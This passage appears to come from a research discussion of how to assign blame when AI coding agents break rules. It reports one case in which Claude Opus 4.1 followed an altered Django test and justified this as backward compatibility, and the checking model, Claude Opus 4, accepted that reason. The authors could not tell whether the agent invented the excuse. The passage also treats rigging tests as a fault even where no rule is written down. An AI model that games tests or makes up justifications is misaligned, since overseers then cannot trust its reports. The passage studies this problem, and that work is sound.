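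The agent's explanation often doesn't show which view fits a particular violation. In one task, Django's MySQL code had to switch from the old `db` setting to the new `database` setting, but an altered test expected the old one to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the old setting precedence and cited backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, which was checking for violations, accepted this as a legitimate reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The same difficulty affects ANCHOR's labels for the causes of failures.

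Each view is right about a different kind of rule. Some rules follow from the purpose of the work, such as not rigging the tests, and an agent that breaks one is at fault even if nobody wrote it down. Others are local choices, such as whether commit messages include an issue number, and the specification is at fault unless the agent ignored clear evidence in the repository. The rule about `_entries` falls between the two. The maintainers are mostly responsible for the first violation, because the agent had no public method to use and an older report to copy. If they then write a clear rule, convert `yearly.py` and confirm that the model received the rule, an agent that knows how to add a method but still reads `_entries` is at fault.
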